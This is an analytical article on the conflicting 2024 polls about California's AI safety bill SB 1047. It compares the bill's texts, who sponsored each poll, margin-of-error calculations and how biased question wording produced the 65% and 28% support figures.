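# The competing opinion polls on California's AI safety bill SB 1047

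## The bill, the groups that polled on it, and how question wording affects answers

In 2024 the California legislature debated SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic misuse and accidents. Supporters and opponents both commissioned opinion polls, which produced opposite results in August. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours AI regulation, surveyed 1,000 California voters on 4 and 5 August and reported 65% support in its press release, *Poll*. The firm Bold Decision ran a survey from 9 to 12 August for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, and found 28% in favour.

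The bill did not change between the two surveys, and opinion on a technical measure seldom moves 37 points in a week. But the pollsters had described the bill in very different terms. To judge either description, readers need some knowledge of what SB 1047 contained at the time.

### What SB 1047 required

The California Legislature's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied only to "covered models". In the final text, these were models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. The bill also applied to a company that adapted an existing covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million doing so.

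The developer's duties all concerned "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity were included too.

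The bill required developers to protect a covered model against theft and misuse before training it, build in the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol describing how they would test it. Before release, they had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to add safeguards. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained. Developers also had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours to the state Attorney General, who would have enforced the bill. Developers could not silence or punish employees who took safety concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner.

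Both August polls took place while an earlier version of the bill, amended on 3 July, was current. That version would have created a Frontier Model Division, a new state office to review developers' yearly certifications, issue guidance and charge fees. On 15 August the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, announced amendments that removed the Division. The amendments moved oversight and enforcement to the Attorney General and gave several remaining tasks to an existing department, the Government Operations Agency (Kohler, 2024, *All Eyes on Sacramento*). Some of the changes came from Anthropic, an AI company that the bill would have regulated.

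| | Text of 3 July | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Division | Yes | No |
| Board of Frontier Models | Five members, supervising the Division | Nine members, approving the Government Operations Agency's rules |
| Yearly statement by a senior executive | To the Division, under penalty of perjury | To the Attorney General, with no perjury clause |
| Standard for the safety protocol | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
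| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |
| Civil penalty on developers | For any breach of the safety duties | Only for a breach that caused harm or an imminent threat |

The July text thus already included the Board of Frontier Models, and the amendments enlarged it. Whether the final bill still created a "new agency" depends on whether the Board counts as one. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reported in *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* that the bill no longer created a new agency, but a later California State Assembly committee analysis called the Board "a new state agency".

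The maximum penalties stayed the same between the July text and the final one, but the conditions for imposing them changed. A court could impose up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model with computing costs of $100 million. Under the July text, a developer risked the penalty for failing to meet any of the safety requirements from 2026 onwards, even if nobody came to harm. The final text reserved it for violations that caused death, bodily injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, although the Attorney General could still ask a court for an injunction without any such harm. A pollster who mentioned fines for non-compliance alone on 9 August therefore described the bill correctly, but the same wording would have been wrong by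 the end of the month.

The official record of actions, which BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) reproduces, gives these dates and votes:

- 7 February 2024: Wiener introduced the bill.
- 21 May: the Senate passed it, 32 to 1.
- 15 August: an Assembly committee approved it with amendments, 11 to 3.
- 28 August: the Assembly passed it, 48 to 16.
- 29 August: the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes, 30 to 9.
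- 29 September: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Wiener's office gave different counts, reporting the Assembly vote as 49 to 15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and the last Senate vote as 29 to 9 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. The Assembly figure probably differs because members changed their votes after the roll call. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) shows members doing this on other bills that day.

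### Who paid for the polls

None of the groups that commissioned these polls was neutral about the bill. Daniel Colson founded AIPI to advocate policies against catastrophic AI risks. According to its mission statement, the field lacked an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion", and AIPI would fill that role. It describes its core mission as demonstrating that the public has valid concerns about AI and wants regulation, and it aims to "pressure lawmakers to take action". AIPI therefore has a motive to prefer questions that bring out support, which is a reason to read its questions closely but does not show that any of them was unfair.

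The bill's sponsors also paid for polling. In California, a sponsor is an outside organisation that formally backs a bill and often helps draft it. SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a San Francisco nonprofit concerned with catastrophic AI risk; Encode Justice, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation; and Economic Security California Action, an advocacy group concerned with corporate power. In Economic Security California Action's *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024), director Teri Olle accused large technology companies of having "put profits over the public interest". All three sponsors wanted the governor to sign the bill, and evidence of large majority support might help persuade him.

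The California Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for the state's employers, opposed the bill, as did Google, Meta, OpenAI and several technology trade associations. According to Kohler, they argued that the state should regulate harmful uses of AI, not the development of models, because rules on development would slow innovation and make California less competitive. A poll showing that voters shared these worries served the Chamber in the same way that a favourable poll served the bill's sponsors.

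### How far chance and sampling could explain the gap

Two careful polls can differ by luck, because each reaches only a small part of the population. The margin of error measures how far luck is likely to carry a result. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a question on which opinion divides about evenly, it is

margin of error ≈ 0.98 / √*n*

The 0.98 is half of 1.96, and 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error is 3.1 percentage points. Halving it requires four times as many respondents.

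Weighting widens the margin of error. If too few young people answer, for example, the pollster counts each young respondent as more than one person, so the result depends more heavily on fewer people. To account for this, the formula can use the "effective" sample size as *n*, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If half of 1,000 respondents have a weight of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, the effective sample size is 800 and the margin is 3.5 points. AIPI gave a margin of 4.9 points for its 1,000 voters, the same as for a simple random sample of 400. Heavy weighting would produce such a figure, but AIPI did not explain it in its release.

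Even with margins that wide, two polls would rarely differ by more than about 7 points by chance (4.9 multiplied by the square root of 2), and the actual gap was more than five times as large.

The formula also assumes that the pollster drew respondents at random, which many online polls do not do. People sign up for opt-in panels themselves, often for a reward, so the margin shows only how much error there would be if the panel behaved like a random sample. In the Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026), Courtney Kennedy, who heads the centre's work on survey methods, warned that opt-in surveys attract "bogus respondents", who rush through the questions to collect the payment. They tend to choose positive answers such as "yes" or "approve", which would inflate support for almost any bill. Kennedy also noted that opt-in and random samples may give similar results when the aim is only to measure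 what all adults think about a topic. She said the known errors are mainly in figures for young adults and for rare behaviours. A poor panel might have shifted either August result by some points, but it is hard to see how it could have produced a 37-point difference.

### What wording does to an unfamiliar question

Most people already have an opinion on abortion or the death penalty when they are interviewed, but they have to form one on the spot about a bill they have never heard of, and the pollster's description may be all they have to go on. The political scientist John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that this is more common than pollsters like to think, because people answer from whatever considerations are uppermost in their minds at that moment, and the question itself helps to put them there. This probably applied to SB 1047, since AIPI itself described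 AI as less politically salient than other topics, and the final bill ran to 26 pages of definitions and duties.

Some people will even give opinions on laws that do not exist. In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues asked Cincinnati-area residents whether "the 1975 Public Affairs Act" should be repealed. About a third took a side, though there was no such act. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion. The Washington Post repeated the question nationally in 1995, and 43% took a side. When the newspaper told some respondents that President Clinton wanted repeal and others that Republicans in Congress did, the share with an opinion rose above half, and Democrats and Republicans tended to follow their own party.

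The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found much the same with real but obscure legislation. In *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), they reported asking Americans about the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978, which hardly anyone knew. About 30% gave a view, but only about 10% did when the question explicitly offered "don't know" as an answer. A pollster can therefore make the public look more or less decided about a bill by choosing whether to offer that option.

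Much of Schuman and Presser's evidence came from split-ballot experiments, in which randomly chosen halves of one sample receive different wordings. Both halves come from the same population at the same time, so any difference beyond chance must come from the wording. With 1,000 people divided in two, chance can produce a difference of about 6 points. The best-known example is a 1940 experiment on speeches against democracy. Among people who gave an opinion, 75% said that the United States should not "allow" such speeches, but only 54% said that it should "forbid" them, though the two amount to the same policy. When Schuman and Presser repeated the test in 1974, tolerance had grown but a gap remained, with 44% saying "not allow" and 28% saying "forbid".

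They also compared ways of balancing a question. Adding only "or do you oppose this?" made almost no difference, but adding a reason to oppose changed people's answers. A question on an AI bill can therefore offer "support" and "oppose" evenly and still be heavily slanted if its description gives reasons for only one side.

Mentioning reasons or consequences in a poll question can shift answers even on a subject that dominates the news. In January 2003, two months before the invasion of Iraq, 68% of Americans in a Pew survey favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule. Support was 25 points lower, at 43%, when the question added that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties. On a state AI safety bill, most respondents would have had little to draw on besides the description in the question, so a gap of 37 points between two quite different descriptions is not surprising.

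Critics of a slanted question often call it a push poll. The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the main professional body for pollsters in the United States, uses the term more narrowly. It defines a push poll as telemarketing disguised as a survey, in which a campaign calls very large numbers of voters, asks one or two loaded questions to spread a message, and usually has no interest in analysing the answers. The association considers message testing, by contrast, to be legitimate research. In message testing, a campaign presents arguments, sometimes harsh and one-sided, to a sample of ordinary survey size to learn which of them persuade. By this standard, a survey of about 1,000 Californians is not a push poll, however slanted its questions, because it reaches far too few people to sway an electorate of some 22 million.

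Message testing becomes misleading if the client publishes the result as a measure of what the public thinks. Pollsters can open a question with the strongest case against a bill to see how voters might respond to an opposition campaign, or list only the safeguards to see how they might respond to the sponsors' campaign. The answers don't show how many people already had a view before they were polled.

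## Supporters' polls, May to August 2024

### The sponsors' poll in May

The earliest of the supporters' polls, David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), took place from 18 to 22 May, the week the Senate passed the bill. The American Prospect, a political magazine, reported that it was commissioned by the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's three sponsors. The survey covered 800 people likely to vote that November and found 77% in favour of the bill, including 55% strongly in favour. Support was 82% among Democrats and 73% among both Republicans and independents.

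The firm selected people from voter records according to how often they had voted before. This sampling method is better than an opt-in panel because people could not volunteer themselves. The firm interviewed them in English or Spanish, by mobile phone, by landline, or online after an email or text message. The stated margin of error was 3.5 points, the figure for a simple random sample of 800.

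The weakness was the description that respondents heard. David Binder Research told them that companies developing the most powerful AI systems would have to test them for safety risks before release. If the tests showed that a system could cause catastrophic harm, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards", and the Attorney General could hold it accountable if it didn't. The examples of harm were disrupting the financial system, shutting down the power grid and creating biological weapons.

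This wording summarized the developers' main duties fairly, but it included no argument against the bill and did not mention the Frontier Model Division or the cost of compliance. Respondents could answer "oppose" only by rejecting reasonable safeguards against biological weapons.

The firm then gave respondents more information about the bill's core provisions, and support rose to 82%. This resembles message testing with only one side's messages. It suggests that hearing more about the safeguards did not put people off, but it does not show how they would have reacted to the opponents' case. Economic Security Project Action, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, nevertheless used the poll as a plain measure of opinion. In September, its *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) cited the poll as showing 77% of California voters "favoring the bill". Those voters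 had answered a question about a three-sentence summary four months earlier, and the bill had been amended several times since.

### AIPI's poll of 9 July

AIPI's first poll on the bill, *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), included arguments from both sides. AIPI surveyed 1,000 Californians from online panels on 9 July. The result was 59% in favour, 20% opposed and 22% not sure. AIPI weighted the answers by education, gender, race, 2020 election results and "survey engagement", a term it did not explain.

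The stated margin of error was 5.2 points, which is wide for 1,000 people. Turning the formula for the margin around gives the size of the random sample that would have been equally precise:

(0.98 / 0.052)² ≈ 355

AIPI appears to have allowed for the effect of weighting in this margin. By contrast, Bold Decision's *August 2024 Statewide Survey Polling Memo SB 1047* (2024) reported a margin of 3.09 points for 1,005 online interviews, exactly the figure for an unweighted random sample of that size.

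AIPI's question began by telling respondents that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken appropriate precautions. The American Prospect later printed only this sentence, leaving out the arguments that followed. In July, respondents next read the supporters' argument that future models might help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, so California had to ensure that developers took precautions. They then read that opponents expected the bill to harm innovation, create needless red tape and push companies out of the state, and thought small and open-source developers would suffer most. According to AIPI's summary, opponents also said that the bill's supporters "are fear mongering".

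That last phrase is the most questionable part. Attacking the other side's motives is a poor argument against a bill, and some respondents may have thought less of the opponents for doing so. The phrase could also have helped the opponents by encouraging people to discount the warnings they had just read. AIPI did not test a version without it, so the size and even the direction of its effect are unknown.

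More importantly, AIPI's description left out the Frontier Model Division, the yearly certification under penalty of perjury and the fees. It also made the penalties sound milder than they were, since the July text did not limit fines to cases of harm. But another omission made the bill look worse, because respondents read that small developers might suffer most but not that the bill covered only extremely expensive models.

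AIPI asked about the Division in a separate question. Support was 53%, with 13% opposed and 34% not sure, the weakest result for any of the eight provisions in the survey. Republicans supported it 36% to 23%. Mentioning the new office in the main question would probably have reduced support for the bill somewhat, but not enough to reverse the result. Even the separate question was worded favorably, because it described the Division's purpose as overseeing compliance with safety requirements and did not mention its cost.

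A comparison with the Binder poll gives some idea of how opposing arguments affect support. Overall support was 18 points lower in July, about three times the combined margin of error. The difference was 11 points among Democrats, 22 among independents and 29 among Republicans. The two firms drew their samples differently and the bill had changed in the meantime, so opposing arguments may not explain the whole difference. But AIPI's own respondents showed a similar pattern. When asked about "safety measures for advanced AI models" without a counter-argument, 74% were in favour, including 66% of Republicans.

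### A "decisive public mandate"

In the press release *New Poll*, AIPI's executive director, Daniel Colson, called the July result a "decisive public mandate for AI regulation". Answers to the poll's other questions make that hard to accept. Asked how state legislators should vote on the bill, 47% of respondents said for, 15% said against and 38% were not sure. Asked whether Governor Newsom should sign it, 52% said yes, 14% preferred a veto and 34% were not sure.

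Support and opposition were both lower when respondents were asked whether legislators should vote for the bill than in the main question. Among people who took a side, about three in four were in favour on both questions, but many respondents who approved of the policy hesitated to tell a legislator what to do.

Respondents were also asked how their representative's support for the bill would affect their vote. 47% said it would make no difference, 38% said they would be more likely to vote for that person, and 16% said less likely. These answers look more like a widespread but mild preference than a mandate, which usually means an instruction that voters care enough about to enforce.

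AIPI then asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, this time without offering "not sure" as an answer. The results were 14%, 60% and 25%, so almost everyone gave an opinion. That must include most of the 38% who could not say how legislators should vote. Schuman and Presser found the same effect with the Agricultural Trade Act.

The press release also emphasized support in the tech industry, where 64% backed the bill, compared with 58% of other respondents. AIPI's breakdown by group does not give the number of tech workers polled. If they were a tenth of the sample, about 100 people, their margin of error would have been roughly 10 points even without weighting, so a 6-point difference means little. Tech workers were also no more likely than others to say that legislators should vote for the bill (46% against 47%). Senator Wiener's announcement of the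 Assembly vote, on the California State Senate website, still described tech workers as "even more likely" than the general public to support the bill.

Some of the figures in the release were wrong. AIPI wrote that support was "even higher" among Democrats, at 71%, and independents, at 51%, although 51% is lower than the overall 59%. It did not give the overall figure for Republicans, 44% in favour and 33% opposed. It also reported that 73% of voters and 70% of tech workers supported mandatory testing for catastrophic harm. The full results show 67% and 60%, and the higher numbers are from the question on emergency shutdown. AIPI also understated tech workers' support for liability, against its own interest, giving it as 60% when it was 73%. These errors look like carelessness, and readers could check them because AIPI had published the full results.

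Allies repeated the headline figures with even fewer reservations. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, described the support as "broad and overwhelming" in *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024). It quoted its director, Anthony Aguirre, on "how united voters" were, although 41% of respondents were opposed or unsure.

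### The early August poll and Anthropic's amendments

After Anthropic proposed changes to the bill, AIPI asked about several of the disputed provisions in its second poll, conducted online on 4 and 5 August. Of those surveyed, 65% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Majorities of Democrats (72%), independents (62%) and Republicans (57%) were in favour.

For each disputed provision, respondents chose between two options:

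- **Enforcement:** 69% wanted the bill to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, and 17% wanted companies to be liable only after a catastrophe, which AIPI presented as Anthropic's proposal.
- **The Frontier Model Division:** 56% wanted to keep it and 16% wanted to remove it.
- **Redactions:** 51% thought companies should not be able to black out parts of their published safety protocols, and 25% thought they should.

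Colson concluded that Californians "oppose Anthropic's attempts to water it down" and this time spoke of an "undeniable public mandate". But very few respondents can have had a view on redacting safety protocols before AIPI asked, since forming one would have meant weighing public scrutiny against trade secrets and the risk of helping attackers. About a quarter chose neither option on redactions, and 28% chose neither on the Division.

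The enforcement result is probably more meaningful, because people can prefer prevention to punishment without knowing anything about AI law. That also limits its use, since most people would likely give the same answer about bridges or medicines. The question also didn't mention any drawbacks of acting early, such as fines for companies that had harmed nobody. AIPI's main question in July described liability for developers whose models caused catastrophic harm, without mentioning penalties before harm, and 59% supported that too. Voters seem to have approved of both approaches when a pollster described them favourably, so the results gave legislators little help in choosing between them.

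### The third poll and the apparent rise in support

AIPI's third poll appeared on 28 August, the day of the Assembly vote. In the Politico newsletter *Newsom’s scaled-back surrogate role*, Gardiner and Korte (2024) reported 70% support for the bill and wrote that both sides were using polls to try to influence Assembly members. They gave no figure for opposition, and neither did The American Prospect. Respondents also said they would blame Newsom if he vetoed the bill and an AI catastrophe followed. That question was more useful as a warning to the governor than as a measure of opinion on the bill, because it asked people to imagine the disaster first.

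AIPI's question opened with exactly the same sentence as in July, although the amendments of 15 August had since removed the Frontier Model Division and narrowed the penalties. AIPI could reuse the sentence because it had never mentioned the Division. For the same reason, the question was poorly suited to measuring whether the amendments had changed anyone's mind.

Support in the three polls was 59%, 65% and 70%, which looks like steady growth. To see whether chance could explain the first step, the margins of the two polls, 5.2 and 4.9 points, have to be combined:

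√(5.2² + 4.9²) ≈ 7.1 points

The 6-point rise from July to early August is within that range. The 11-point rise from July to the third poll would exceed it, even if the third poll's margin were as wide as July's. But this holds only if AIPI asked the same question in the same way each time, which the opening sentence alone does not establish.

There is a further reason for doubt in the figures for July and early August:

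| | 9 July | 4–5 August | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support the bill | 59% | 65% | +6 |
| Oppose the bill | 20% | 25% | +5 |
| Not sure about the bill | 22% | about 10% | −12 |
| Agree more with supporters' arguments | 57% | 70% | +13 |
| Agree more with opponents' arguments | 16% | 16% | 0 |
| Support safety measures | 74% | 83% | +9 |
| Support cybersecurity protections | 73% | 83% | +10 |
| Support shutdown capability | 73% | 82% | +9 |
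| Support liability for catastrophic harm | 70% | 80% | +10 |

Net support for the bill barely changed, rising from 39 points to 40. Support and opposition both grew because the share of people who were unsure fell by 12 points. That fall is too large to be chance, since the combined margin of error for percentages of this size is about 5 points.

A change in AIPI's survey is a likelier cause of the shift in answers than news coverage, though coverage may have helped some people make up their minds as the dispute over the bill intensified during July. A technical bill is unlikely to have become so much better known in under four weeks. Many answers also moved together. The rises on the four provisions were nearly identical, and the share who could not choose between the two sides' arguments fell by 13 points, almost as much as the share unsure about the bill. AIPI may have recruited more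 engaged respondents, made "not sure" less prominent or changed the order of the questions. If so, part of the apparent growth in support came from AIPI's methods.

### Criticism and AIPI's replies

The Guardian reported in October that opponents dismissed the polls as biased because groups sympathetic to the bill had commissioned or conducted them. This objection is weak on its own, since any slant still has to show up in the wording, the sample or the reporting. In AIPI's case, the best evidence of bias is the omission of the bill's burdens, the "fear mongering" line and the inflated language of the press releases.

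A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill, whom The American Prospect did not name, defended AIPI's wording. The strategist told the magazine that the third poll "at least attempts to present balanced arguments", but accepted that people could disagree about which arguments it should have used.

AIPI responded to criticism of its polls mainly by working with an opponent on a new one. In September Colson wrote the survey with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. In the announcement, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, AIPI acknowledged "criticism of past public opinion research" and called the new questions balanced.

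The changes in wording correspond closely to the faults of the July question. Colson and Ball told respondents about audits, certification, lawsuits by the Attorney General and a new state board. They dropped the charge of fear mongering and gave the opponents a proper argument, that the bill could harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry. The sample still came from online panels and the interviews were still only in English, so Ball's involvement addressed the complaints about wording but not any problems with the sampling.

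## The Chamber of Commerce poll and the dispute over its wording, August 2024

By early August, supporters of SB 1047 were citing polls as evidence of public support. According to the Politico newsletter *Sacramento’s AI fight goes national* (2024), published on 8 August, they were relying on public opinion and warnings from technology veterans to counter much wealthier opponents. Teri Olle, whose group co-sponsored the bill, told Politico that the public was "begging policymakers to make decisions". Bold Decision began interviewing voters for the Chamber of Commerce on 9 August.

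### How the Chamber released the poll

Adam Rosenblatt, a partner at Bold Decision, surveyed 1,005 Californians likely to vote that November, online from 9 to 12 August. He reported in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024) that 28% supported the bill, 46% opposed it and 26% were neutral. Opponents also felt more strongly, with 21% strongly opposed and 11% strongly in favour. In a separate question, 51% thought policies for safe AI development were best made at the federal level, 25% preferred the state level and 24% did not know.

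Rosenblatt disclosed less about his methods than AIPI had in July. He did not explain how he found respondents, how he decided who was a likely voter or whether he weighted the answers, and he gave no breakdown by party. He addressed his memo to "interested parties" and did not name the Chamber in it. He presented the five questions as "key highlights", so the survey may have included others.

The poll reached the press on 28 August, the day of the Assembly vote. Gardiner and Korte reported in Politico that the Chamber was circulating it, and that more voters opposed the bill than supported it after hearing that it could push "investment and jobs away from California". That gave readers some warning about the question, but the article included no percentages and did not mention what respondents had read about fines and startups.

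The Chamber had not published the full results when the newsletter came out that morning, so readers could not look up the questions online. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, obtained the results for The American Prospect, and the Chamber posted them that afternoon or evening. The magazine later corrected his article's suggestion that a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm opposed to the bill, had seen the data early.

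### What respondents read before the bill came up

The poll opened with two routine questions about AI. In the first, 87% of respondents said they had heard "a lot" or "some" about AI recently. In the second, 33% said their general view of AI was positive, 26% said it was negative, and the rest were neutral or unsure.

The third question began with a short case for the AI industry. Respondents read that California had long been a global leader in technology, that many people expected AI to benefit consumers, and that "experts" thought AI could bring the state $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. Rosenblatt then asked how important it was for California to lead the AI industry, and 80% said "very" or "somewhat".

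The jobs figure is hard to believe. California had about 18 million jobs in 2024, so 11 million more would be an increase of about 60% in five years. According to CalChamber's news release of 21 August, *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* (2024), one AI-related sector employed about 111,000 people in the state in 2023, roughly a hundredth of the 11 million. The investment figure is less extravagant at $80 billion a year, about three times the release's figure for investment in Bay Area AI startups in 2023. Rosenblatt did not name the experts behind either estimate.

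This introduction probably affected answers to the next question, which was about the bill. Four in five respondents had just said that California's lead in AI mattered to them, and they now read that the bill might drive AI companies away. Many would have found it awkward to then support the bill. Rosenblatt reported no version of the survey without the third question, so the size of the effect is unknown.

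In his summary, Rosenblatt also presented some of his own introductory text as the voters' opinion. He wrote that they "recognize the rich history of the state" in driving innovation and "express great concern" about the effect of laws such as SB 1047 on innovation and jobs. He had not asked about either in any of the five questions. Respondents had read about the state's history in the introduction to the third question and about lost jobs in the question on the bill.

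### Checking the bill question against the bill

In the question on SB 1047, Rosenblatt told respondents that the bill would create a new state regulatory agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" and would expose "small startup companies" to possible fines of "tens of millions of dollars" for failing to carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". Respondents also read that "some say" such burdensome regulations could lead companies to leave California, taking investment and jobs with them. Rosenblatt then asked whether, given everything they had just read, they supported or opposed "a proposal like SB 1047".

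He gave no argument in favour of the bill and did not mention its purpose. Respondents read nothing about safety tests, weapons, cyberattacks or catastrophic harm. The word "safe" first appeared in the next question, which was about federal and state policy.

The poll's claim that the bill would create a new agency was broadly true at the time of the interviews. The bill's text of 3 July included the Frontier Model Division, and few respondents would have cared that this was technically a division of an existing agency. The poll's description of the Division's role was less accurate. Developers would have written their own safety protocols and would only have had to "consider" the Division's guidance. The Division could not have approved or banned a model. It would have had power over which models the bill covered, because from 2027 it could have reset the computing thresholds by regulation.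 It would also have proposed jury instructions for lawsuits under the bill, which might have given its views some weight in court.

By 28 August the bill no longer included the Division. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), a log of the bill's versions, dates the amended texts to 19 and 22 August. The Chamber could still have cited the enlarged Board of Frontier Models as a new state body, but the Board's main job was to approve another agency's rules.

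The claim about small startups was the least defensible. The bill covered companies for training a new model only if they spent more than $100 million on the computing power. Some firms that Silicon Valley calls startups can afford that, but they are not small. The law firm Morgan Lewis wrote in *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024) that the requirements were less likely to affect AI startups, "at least in the near term". *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary from the think tank Brookings, said that potentially the most widespread misrepresentation was that the bill applied directly to startups and small businesses.

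The July text did leave one possible way for a smaller company to be covered. It applied to anyone who fine-tuned an existing covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 computing operations, and it set no minimum cost for doing so. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, fine-tuning on that scale would cost

(3 × 10^25 / 10^26) × $100 million = $30 million

This was still far more than a small startup could afford, but the cost would have fallen as computing became cheaper. The final text largely fixed this problem by adding the $10 million minimum.

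Opponents' better argument was that the bill would hurt startups indirectly. Many startups build on models that larger companies release openly, and those companies might stop releasing them for fear of being sued. In its August release, the Chamber cited a warning from the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li about the bill's effect on open-source development. Rosenblatt could have asked about that, but he instead told respondents that small startups themselves might have to pay fines.

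Fines in the "tens of millions" were possible for large developers. At 10% of computing costs, a first fine of $20 million required a model that had cost at least $200 million. At 30%, a repeat offence could bring a fine of $30 million or more for any newly trained model under the bill. But a company that had spent $30 million on fine-tuning would have risked $3 million for a first violation and $9 million for later ones, if a court counted only the fine-tuning. The smallest companies that the July text could plausibly have reached would therefore not have faced fines as large as those described to respondents.

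The phrase "orders from state bureaucrats" was wrong under both versions of the bill. The bill itself set out developers' duties, and no state official could have fined a company for disobeying an order. The Attorney General would have had to sue, and a court would have decided the penalty.

Rosenblatt's suggestion that a company could be fined without having harmed anyone was correct only until the August amendments. Safe Secure AI's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the sponsors' summary of the changes, included the new limit on penalties, so the Chamber could easily have learned of it before circulating the poll.

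The claim that companies would leave was a forecast that some people did make. The Chamber's release promoted an analysis by Encina Advisors, which concluded that substantial parts of California's AI-related industries would shut down or move away. The release gives figures for the industry's size, wages and tax payments, but it does not estimate how many companies would leave. Lovely pointed out that the bill would apply to anyone doing business in California, so a developer that still sold its models there could not avoid it by moving its head office. When he asked researchers at leading AI companies about the idea, they scoffed at it, and one called it "complete nonsense". They were anonymous and would not have made such decisions, so their view is not strong evidence either.

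The last question, on federal and state policy, has similar problems. Respondents had just read a hostile description of a state law and nothing about a federal one, and the answer choices did not include action by both levels of government. In the joint poll a month later, AIPI and Ball worded the question differently and found more support for California taking the lead than for leaving the matter to the federal government.

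### The criticism and the Chamber's defence

Senator Wiener told The American Prospect that the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". Olle called the poll "questionable at best and devious at worst". Both were campaigning for the bill, and Olle's group was one of the sponsors that had promoted the May poll, which gave respondents no opposing argument. The Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill also called the question "really badly biased".

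Denise Davis, replying for the Chamber, said the question came directly from language in the bill and pointed to the text on financial penalties. This is a fair defence of the question's mention of a new agency and, in part, of its mention of fines. But the words "bureaucrats" and "burdensome" do not appear in the bill's July text, and the only orders it mentions would come from a court or, in an emergency, from the Governor. Its opening findings do mention startups, but as companies that should have access to AI innovation and computing power. Davis's defence also does not justify using the poll on 28 August, when the Division was no longer in the bill and developers no longer risked fines for violations that caused no harm or imminent threat.

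Lovely was unfair to the Chamber in one respect, because he compared its question with the amended bill without telling readers that an earlier text was current during the interviews. Wiener's phrase "made-up bill" is also an exaggeration, though it describes the question's wording about startups and bureaucrats' orders reasonably well.

Olle and the strategist both also said that even such a slanted question had not produced a majority against the bill. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a quarter of respondents chose "neutral" and 62% of those who took a side were opposed.

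Wiener also called the question a push poll, as did the headline of Lovely's article. It was not one under the strict definition, because Rosenblatt surveyed only about a thousand people.

The survey was closer to message testing, but a crude form of it. To learn which arguments persuade people, a pollster has to ask for their views before and after they hear the arguments, or give different arguments to different groups. Rosenblatt reported only one question on the bill, and it combined all the claims, so the Chamber could not have learned from it whether the agency, the fines or the threat to jobs had turned people against the bill.

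He then published the result as a measure of opinion. A heading in his memo reads "46% oppose SB1047 compared to just 28% support", without the words "a proposal like". Below it, he added that voters gave these answers "when presented with information" about the bill, but he did not say there that all the information came from one side. The Chamber poll is therefore best described as a one-sided message test that its client used as evidence of what voters thought.

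### Why the two August polls were 58 points apart

AIPI had finished its second poll only four days before Bold Decision started.

| | AIPI | Chamber poll |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 4–5 August | 9–12 August |
| Respondents | 1,000 California voters, online | 1,005 likely voters, online |
| Arguments presented | Both sides | Opponents only |
| Option for people without a side | "Not sure" | "Neutral" |
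| Support | 65% | 28% |
| Oppose | 25% | 46% |
| Net support | +40 | −18 |

Net support has a wider margin of error than a single percentage, because it combines two results from the same sample. If *s* is the share in favour, *o* the share opposed and *n* the effective sample size, it is

margin for net support = 1.96 × √((*s* + *o* − (*s* − *o*)²) / *n*)

For the Chamber poll this gives 5.2 points. For AIPI, whose stated margin implies an effective sample of 400, it gives 8.4 points. Combining them gives the difference that chance might produce between the two polls:

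√(5.2² + 8.4²) ≈ 9.9 points

If weighting had also cut Rosenblatt's effective sample to 400, the combined figure would still be about 12 points, while the actual gap was 58 points.

The answer options explain at most part of the gap. People with weak opinions may be more comfortable choosing "neutral" than "not sure", which could help explain why 26% chose it. But even if all of them had supported the bill instead, net support would have risen only to +8, 32 points below AIPI's result.

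News coverage is an unlikely explanation too, because few voters would have followed it closely. In the week of AIPI's poll, Li published a commentary against the bill and Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote to Wiener to oppose it, while the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton publicly supported it.

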